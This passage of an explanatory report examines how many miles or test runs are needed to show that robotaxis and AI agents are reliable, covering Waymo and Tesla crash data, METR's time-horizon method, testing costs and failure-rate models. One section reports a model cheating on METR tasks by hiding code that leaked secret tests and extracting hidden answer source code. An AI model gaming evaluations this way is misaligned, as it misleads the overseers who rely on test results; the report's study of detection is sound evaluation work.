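Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. It includes them in its "serious injury or worse" category instead. A car that causes 95% fewer serious crashes probably causes fewer fatal ones too, but three crashes can't show that fatal crashes fall by the same proportion.

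The distances above may also be too short. In the IIHS data, about a fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, and none of Waymo's did. Fatal crashes are probably less common per mile on the slower streets where Waymo mostly drives, so the human death rate used for comparison would be lower and the test would take more miles. At its current pace of about 200 million miles a year, Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles that RAND calculated for estimating the death rate to within 20%.

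### New cities, roads and software

A total of 271 million miles describes an average over the places where the cars drove. The IIHS results differ widely between cities.

| City, 2021–2024 | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
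| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result comes from two crashes in just over half a million miles, so Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. By June 2026, its cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark.

San Francisco's result is harder to explain, because 25 crashes are enough to make a real difference from Phoenix plausible. Waymo's cars crashed about 40% more often per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix. But most of the gap between the two cities' reductions comes from human drivers, who had only about half as many police-reported crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA suggests that the cities may differ in which crashes the police record. The reporting threshold is $300 of damage in Arizona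 and $1,000 in California.

The choice of benchmark matters even more for injuries. IIHS counts 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco area, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises its figure by a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense parts of the city where its cars drive, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers by either measure, 76% fewer according to IIHS and 90% fewer according to Waymo. But comparing one study's human rate with the other's Waymo rate could be misleading.

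A company that wants proof of safety from a new city alone has to start counting miles from zero there. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 without a serious-injury crash, which its website shows as a 100% reduction. Human drivers there have about 0.22 such crashes per million miles, so a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of driving that far without one. Showing at 95% confidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of these crashes than Atlanta's human drivers would take nearly 14 million miles without one. In practice, nobody ignores Waymo's other 263 million miles, but how much they should count depends on how similar Atlanta is to Phoenix, and crash counts don't measure that similarity.

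The record includes almost no driving in some conditions. Waymo says that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall and that it has driven only limited miles on freeways. Freeways and interstates account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS areas. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to Waymo's use of streets it has mapped in advance. No number of extra miles on dry, mapped city streets will show how often the same cars would crash on an icy freeway.

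Waymo's total also combines every software version since the service began, which creates a similar problem. Waymo defends this by pointing out that splitting the miles reduces statistical power, and that researchers who study automatic braking combine systems from several carmakers. Combining versions is reasonable for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes, but it doesn't show whether the newest version is safe.

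A growing fleet makes that second question easier to answer. Suppose a version stays in use for three months and drives 50 million miles. At Waymo's current rate, it would have about 34 injury crashes, enough to estimate its injury rate to within about a third. Human drivers would have ten or eleven serious crashes over the same distance, so a version with only one or two would clearly be doing better. But human drivers would have only about one fatal crash over that distance, so each version would be replaced before it had driven enough to show a lower rate of fatal crashes.

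### Tesla's clean record

Tesla has a much shorter record and has published much less about it. In July 2026, Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying, "We have had zero notable incidents." He added that any reports were of other vehicles hitting stationary Teslas.

If the 380,000 miles are treated as a zero-failure test, we can be 95% confident that such incidents happen less than about 7.9 times per million miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. A fleet with the same crash rate would have a 21% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one. To show with the same confidence that its cars crash less often than those drivers, Tesla would need about 740,000 miles without a crash of that kind.

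Tesla did not define "notable," which weakens the claim further. A company that decides after the fact which incidents count can nearly always report none. Waymo and IIHS count crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hits a stopped car. In the IIHS sample, Waymo's car was stopped in 28 of its 64 crashes.

A million unsupervised miles without a failure would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 3.0 per million miles, below the human rate for police-reported crashes. Ten million would lower it to 0.3, still above the 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's human benchmark. Tesla announced on December 2, 2026 that its cars had driven ten million autonomous miles. But Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't say whether the total includes supervised rides or testing before the service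 opened.

Counting only unsupervised miles could change the result by a large factor. According to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles by July. About 85% of those miles had a safety monitor in the car. A monitor can prevent a crash, so those miles are weak evidence of how the car would do alone. If the same share applied to the ten million, only about 1.5 million would be unsupervised, and even a perfect record would put the limit at 2.0 per million miles.

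The record is no longer free of crashes, either. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight in the two months after Tesla launched the Cybercab, its robotaxi without a steering wheel. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened while the cars were operating as driverless taxis, at no more than about five miles per hour. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver. The crashes sound mostly minor, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the Cybercab's mileage. Tesla could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its unsupervised miles for each city, as Waymo does voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to make every company report its miles by month and location.

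### Mileage rules and the pace of improvement

A regulator's minimum test mileage can be far below what is statistically necessary. In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed that companies test cars for at least 50,000 miles at each stage before moving to the next, and heavy trucks for at least 500,000 miles. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that a car crashes fewer than 60 times per million miles, which is about 15 times the human rate in the IIHS study. A car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would have a 13% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without a crash. Testing over this distance can reveal frequent faults, but the regulator needs other evidence to judge whether the car is as safe as a human driver.

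The faster the cars improve, the faster the required mileage grows. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) roughly estimates that the time Tesla's supervised driving software can drive before a person has to intervene was doubling about every 20 months. AI agents' time horizon on software tasks had been doubling about every seven months. At Tesla's pace, a tenfold improvement would take five and a half years. The estimate can't be converted into a crash rate, because interventions are much more common than crashes.

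If crashes became rarer at the same pace, a fleet would have to double its mileage every 20 months to keep having the same number of them. Waymo's mileage has grown faster than that, from about 40 million driverless miles in 2024 to about 51 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone, a fivefold increase in annual pace in roughly two years.

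## Why do tests of AI agents grow longer and dearer as the agents improve?

Passengers help pay for Waymo's miles, but a company that tests an AI agent usually pays for every run itself. It often also pays people to write the tasks, complete them first and check the results. These costs rise as agents improve, because testers need harder tasks, more runs or both.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A tester learns very little from a run that an agent is almost certain to pass. Under the logistic model that many testers use, the information in one run is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a pass. This product is largest, at 0.25, when the agent passes half of the time, and it drops to 0.09 at a 90% pass rate and about 0.01 at 99%. To estimate an agent's ability equally well, a tester needs about 25 times as many runs on tasks with a 99% pass rate as on tasks with a 50% rate. Tasks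 that the agent almost never passes are just as uninformative.

Switching to harder tasks solves this problem when measuring capability, but not when validating reliability, which requires knowing how often the agent fails at the original tasks.

### How METR fits a time horizon

The evaluator METR has had to keep looking for harder tasks. Its main suite consists mostly of self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can grade. METR runs an agent six times on each task. It then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, P, on a task that takes a human expert time t:

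P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of ten hours and succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. Then β is about 0.86, and the agent's chance of success on a 50-hour task is 20% under this curve.

To place the curve, METR needs some tasks the agent can solve and some it can't. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that this mix lets METR bracket the agent's ability. If an agent solves nearly everything, the results show where the curve is high but not where it falls, so a horizon of ten hours may fit them almost as well as one of fifty.

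The curve also assumes that tasks get steadily harder for an AI as the logarithm of the time a human needs for them increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The assumption was close to true for most task lengths, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

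### Running out of long tasks

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also revised 53 tasks. Most removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks on which agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

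The extra tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. Three weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval was wider than any before it.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
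| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the suite, which contained few very long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from no progress since Opus 4.5 to nearly three times that prediction. Her colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but she still concluded that her forecasts had been much too conservative.

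In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

Adding tasks can also change the results for models that METR has already tested. With the larger suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A tester who keeps extending a suite therefore has to rerun old models to compare them fairly with new ones, but some old models are no longer available.

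Suites of short tasks also become too easy to measure improved models precisely. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, solved so many of these tasks that the testers could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028.

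### How long would a person take?

To place a task on its scale, METR must know how long a person needs to do it. For its original 2025 paper, it collected more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, that labour would cost about $250,000. Of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, only 286 succeeded.

Timing people becomes more expensive as tasks get longer, and METR has often relied on estimates instead. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the January suite.

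Even measured times depend on whom METR hires and how it treats failed attempts. METR (2026) acknowledged that different conventions could shift the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Top engineers would be faster than the professionals it hired. METR also leaves failed attempts out of its averages, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. If it treated a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours, its task lengths would increase.

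*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to measure how much these choices matter. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If the human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The horizon for Opus 4.6 could then be 5 hours or 28 hours instead of 12.

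The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This reassures forecasters, who mostly care about the trend, more than it does a company that wants to know whether an agent can do an eight-hour job. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, and ErnestScribbler had no data to check whether it did.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

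AI agents have kept getting better at finishing long tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year.

The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates because measuring them is expensive. If METR wanted three successful human attempts at a 40-hour task, and half of all attempts failed after taking just as long, it would have to pay for about 240 hours of work, or $24,000 at $100 an hour. Ten such tasks would cost about as much as all the human attempts behind the original suite.

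The open-ended tasks are expensive for a different reason, because a program can't grade them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. Faisal notes, though, that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The suite has only a few of them, so it gives little basis for predicting how quickly models will improve at this kind of work.

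### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a work week, still fails half of the tasks of that length, so a user who wants 99% success has to choose much shorter ones. With β at 0.86, as in the earlier example, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, or about 12 minutes for this agent.

METR doesn't publish such figures, partly because it would need many more short tasks and partly because broken tasks and choices of method would affect the results much more. If one task in a hundred has a faulty grader, that task alone causes as many failures as a 99% reliable agent would make on its own. Calculating the 99% horizon from the existing curve isn't a good substitute, because twelve minutes is within the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so the curve is least trustworthy there.

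METR expects the trend at higher reliability levels to be similar, because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If the shape of the curve doesn't change, 99% success on eight-hour tasks requires a 50% horizon of about 1,660 hours, or 41 work weeks. An agent with a 40-hour horizon today would need a little over five doublings to reach that, which would take about 19 months at the pace in the November update. This is only a rough extrapolation, and evaluators would still have to test the agent.

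### Showing 99% success on eight-hour tasks

To show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, an agent must pass 299 tasks in a row. If each task would take a person eight hours, the full test would take a person 2,392 hours, or about 60 work weeks.

The agent itself needs less time than a person. If it works four times as fast, each eight-hour task takes it two hours, and the whole test takes 598 hours of running time. With 299 copies running at once, the test would finish in two hours. One guide to the price is a 24-hour run through a video game, described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The run cost $571 in tokens, the units of text in which companies bill for AI models. At that rate, about $24 an hour, the model's share of the cost of the eight-hour test would be about $14,000.

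The next table applies the same speed and price to other tests. Longer tasks and higher reliability multiply each other's effect on the cost.

| What the tester shows, at 95% confidence | Passes in a row | Human-equivalent hours | Running hours | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% success on one-hour tasks | 29 | 29 | 7 | $170 |
| 99% success on one-hour tasks | 299 | 299 | 75 | $1,800 |
| 99% success on eight-hour tasks | 299 | 2,392 | 598 | $14,000 |
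| 99% success on 40-hour tasks | 299 | 11,960 | 2,990 | $72,000 |
| 99.9% success on 40-hour tasks | 2,995 | 119,800 | 29,950 | $720,000 |

Finding enough tasks may be harder than paying for the runs. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, about a tenth of what the test needs. Passing all 31 would show only that an agent succeeds at least 91% of the time. Running each task ten times would not make up for the missing tasks, because runs of the same task aren't independent. A company with plenty of suitable work can take tasks from its own records, and these will also resemble the work the agent will do.

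### The rest of the bill

People's time can easily cost more than running the model. The following estimate for the 299 eight-hour tasks assumes that people earn $100 an hour and spend an hour grading each result and 15 minutes checking each run for cheating.

| Part of the bill | Amount | Cost | Needed to validate reliability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | 598 running hours | $14,000 | Yes |
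| Grading by a person | 299 hours | $30,000 | Yes, unless a program can grade |
| Checking for cheating | 75 hours | $7,500 | Yes |
| Timing one person on each task | 2,392 hours | $239,000 | No |

Human baselines, by far the largest expense, are necessary only for measuring capability. METR needs them to measure how long its tasks take people. A company that wants to know how often an agent fails on the company's invoices or bug reports doesn't need to know how long a person would take. METR's search for the best software setup around each new model is also a cost of measuring capability, since a company checking reliability should test the setup it will use.

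Without the human baselines, the full test costs about $52,000, or $173 a task. But the tester can stop at the first failure, so an agent that fails often costs much less to test. If an agent fails one task in five, the test lasts five tasks on average and costs less than $900. If it fails one in a hundred, the average cost is about $16,000, and if it fails one in a thousand, about $45,000.

Grading has to be very accurate when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly rejects one good result in a hundred, even an agent that never fails would have only a 5% chance of passing all 299 tasks. The tester could ask a second person to review every rejection, which takes little work because there are few of them. Finding bad results that the grader accepted takes much more work, because the second person would have to review all the passes.

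Cheating makes grading harder, and some newer models do it more often. METR defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

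The same decision could determine whether an agent passes a reliability test. An agent that cheats on one task in a hundred and makes no other mistakes will pass if nobody notices, and will almost certainly fail if reviewers catch every case and count it as a failure. The tester therefore has to decide before the test whether a correct result obtained by cheating counts as a success.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people then review the suspicious runs. Evaluating one model takes about 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but the software or the tasks often break and METR has to restart. With the reviews, the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR doesn't have the capacity to cover every release. In the summer of 2026, its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7,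 Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

Repeated runs are another large expense, and they add less precision than the same number of runs on different tasks. GPT-5's results varied from run to run on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If its overall pass rate on tasks near its horizon is one half, 600 runs, six on each of 100 tasks, give an average about as precise as 138 runs on 138 different tasks. Repeating runs still makes sense for METR, because another run costs far less than another long task. It also shows which tasks the agent passes only some of the time.

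The cost of evaluating agents varies widely. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project to compare agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 a run. But a single pass through GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, has cost as much as $2,829. That is about $17 for each of its 165 tasks, more than nine times the leaderboard's average cost per run. At that price, running GAIA five times to measure consistency would cost about $14,000.

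### Can testers use fewer tasks?

Researchers have found a way to avoid nearly all the cost of static benchmarks, in which a model answers fixed questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions. This works because models' answers follow strong patterns, so a model's answers to a few questions predict its answers to the rest.

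Agent benchmarks are much harder to shorten than MMLU. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) dropped between 44% and 70% of the tasks, which makes a benchmark two or three times cheaper, compared with 140 times for MMLU. An agent's score depends on both the model and the software around it, so results from earlier agents are a less reliable guide to how a new one will do. The shorter benchmarks still ranked agents in nearly the same order but were worse at predicting their actual scores. Dropping 70% of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs would still leave a cost of about $12,000, while a 140-fold reduction would bring it below $300.

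The method keeps tasks that earlier agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time, the range where each run is most informative. As agents improve, they pass more of these tasks almost every time, so testers have to find new tasks in that range.

This kind of shortening doesn't work for a zero-failure test. A tester who wants to show 99% success needs 299 passes on tasks that represent the agent's work, including the many it nearly always gets right. Without those easy tasks, the test would no longer measure the agent's failure rate at work.

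### Cheaper models

Cottier and colleagues (2025) at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of using AI models to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest of these rates, the $14,000 of model use in the eight-hour test would cost about $1,600 a year later and less than $200 after two years.

Agents are also cheap compared with people. In its original paper, METR found that most successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have been paid for the same task. The $24 an hour from the video game run gives a similar result, since an agent that works four times as fast as a person would cost $6 for each hour of human work it replaces. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written with early access to the model, puts the model's price as an engineer at less than $6 for each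 hour the model works. At that price, running the model on the 299 tasks would cost less than $3,600.

Cheap runs help most when the tasks already exist and a program can grade the results. A company could then afford to test every update, or to run 2,995 tasks instead of 299. It could also use the longer tests that allow a few failures, which are fairer to good agents.

If people do the grading, the savings are much smaller. A model that is ten times cheaper cuts the bill for the eight-hour test only from about $52,000 to $39,000, because grading and checking for cheating still cost the same. Language models can take over some of this work, and METR already uses them to search for suspicious runs. But a grader built on the same model as the agent may miss the same mistakes, so people would still have to check a sample of its decisions.

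A company testing this year's agent also doesn't pay the price of matching last year's performance. The newest models often cost more, and developers give them longer tasks. If the length of those tasks grows tenfold a year, as the November trend implies, the price of an hour of human-equivalent work has to fall tenfold a year to keep the model's share of the bill constant. Each additional nine of reliability would still multiply that share by ten.

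## Do agents fail at a constant rate?

A thousand one-hour runs can replace a single thousand-hour run only if the agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next moment, stays constant. If the hazard rate rises during a run, the short runs leave out the riskiest part and make the agent look more reliable than it would be on a long job. If it falls, they make the agent look less reliable.

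### The half-life model

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay on the research group Forethought's website, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that agents fail at a roughly constant rate. Suppose an agent must get all N equal steps of a task right, and has the same independent chance p of success at each step. Its chance of completing the task is pᴺ, which falls exponentially as the task gets longer. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

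Such an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the half-life is its 50% time horizon. If the horizon is h, then exp(−h/MTBF) = 1/2, which gives

MTBF = h / ln 2 ≈ 1.44h

Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, would have an MTBF of about 17 hours. Both figures are in human working time. If the agent works four times as fast as a person, it fails about once every 4.3 hours of running.

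The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate q:

T(q) = h × ln q / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours can therefore complete 3.9-hour tasks with 80% success, ten-minute tasks with 99% success and one-minute tasks with 99.9% success.

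Ord drew these exponential curves over METR's early results for six agents. They fitted about as well as METR's own curves, although they have one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Given that 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close for such noisy data. But Ord didn't run a formal statistical test.

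The model fitted people less well. They succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, so at a constant failure rate they should have succeeded on only 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the group may have mixed people of different abilities.

### Similar at 50%, far apart at 99%

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, the standard next step in survival analysis:

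S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was 0.37 for people. When k is 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

The next table compares three curves for an agent with a 12-hour horizon. METR's logistic curve has a slope β of 0.86, as in the earlier examples.

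| What the curve gives | Constant rate | METR's logistic curve | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% horizon | 1.8 hours | 56 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% horizon | 1 minute | 14 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 23% | 20% |

A company that needs 99% success could give this agent ten-minute tasks if one curve is right, but almost nothing if another is. In Ord's own comparison, the 99% horizon was a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord leaned towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data. He concluded that the 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

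In March 2026, METR compared more curves by checking how well each predicted an agent's results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted best, and the Weibull did about as well as METR's original method. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

A few failures on easy tasks can greatly change an agent's estimated time horizons. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. This happened because the best-fitting curve is much steeper without those failures.

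METR also tried a curve on which the success rate never rises above 99.5%, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. An agent that follows this curve has no 99.9% horizon, however short its tasks. A tester would have to run thousands of short tasks to find out whether a given agent has one.

### Do longer tasks reveal the hazard?

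*Beyond pass@1* compares ten open models on 396 tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours, with three runs of each task in each of two software setups. In the simpler setup, average success was 76% on the shortest tasks, 60% and 51% on the two middle groups, and 52% on the longest.

As tasks take people longer, success declines much more slowly than it would at a constant failure rate. DeepSeek V3 passed 93% of the shortest tasks and 80% of the longest. Even if all the shortest tasks took the full five minutes, a constant rate would leave it with at most 17% success at two hours. The paper describes the decline as faster than a constant rate would produce, but it treats tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as only about four times as long as the shortest ones.

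The time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. Document-processing tasks that took people 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight tool calls, while coding tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25. With partial credit, average coding scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document-processing scores barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71.

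*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) counted steps instead, using 10,664 runs of nine older models on four kinds of artificial task. In the task most like an agent's work, the model had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed one link at a time, so it couldn't plan its steps in advance. The last column below is the eight-step result squared, which is what a constant failure rate would give at 16 steps.

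| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

All of these results are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs each, so small differences mean little. But Qwen2.5-72B apparently passed only two of the longest tasks, when it would have passed about eleven at a constant failure rate. GPT-4o-mini's pass rate dropped most steeply earlier, between four and eight steps.

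Mittal nevertheless summarizes the results with a constant-rate law, in which a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H if each step succeeds with probability r. This law fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The average r was 0.61, which under this law means a 2% chance of completing an eight-step task and almost no chance of completing a 100-step one.

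The paper, however, projects success rates of 42% at eight steps and 24% at 100, and it doesn't explain the difference. These projections would mean an agent fails at about 10% of its first eight steps but only 0.3% of the steps between the 30th and the 100th. That is the opposite of the pattern in the table, so the projections are not a sound basis for planning.

Mittal also found that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This doesn't prove that the hazard rose, because the agents rarely recovered from mistakes. If one wrong account balance makes every later balance wrong, the share of correct steps falls even if the chance of making a first mistake stays the same.

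### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by checking each answer against the model's own previous answer, right or wrong. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The models' accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on.

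To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. With only correct answers in the history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers put in, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong, and this was true of larger models too. The researchers called this self-conditioning, and suggested that a model trained to continue a text also continues its mistakes.

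Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were wrong. Most current agents reason this way, so self-conditioning probably matters less now than it did for models without reasoning. However, Sinha and colleagues found signs of it in more realistic agent tests, where models have many more ways to go wrong than in adding numbers.

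Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,750 steps.

The evidence is mixed on whether a shorter history helps. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, but in Mittal's study, success fell faster with task length when agents saw a shortened history. An agent may lose useful information along with its old mistakes, so a tester can't assume that shortening the history keeps the hazard constant.

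### How easy and hard tasks imitate a falling hazard

An agent's hazard can also seem to fall even when it is constant on every task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with an MTBF of one hour, and the other half are easy, with an MTBF of 100 hours. In the first hour, 32% of runs fail. In the second hour, 18% of the runs still going fail, and by the tenth hour only about 1% of them fail per hour. The rate falls because most runs on hard tasks fail early, so nearly all the remaining runs are on easy tasks.

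A tester who sees only the one-hour results and assumes a single constant failure rate would predict 2% success at ten hours. The true average is 45%, because the agent completes 90% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this kind of mixture could produce any logistic curve of METR's type with a slope β of 1 or less. The slope is in this range when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon (roughly 70 minutes against 12 hours), so its curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Likewise, a Weibull k of 0.6 across a whole suite shows only that k within a task is at least 0.6. The results that changed Ord's mind therefore don't show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

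Tasks do differ this much in practice. GPT-5 passed every run of about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and failed every run of another third. If it had a 50% chance on each of these tasks, six runs of a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all the runs had the same result in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

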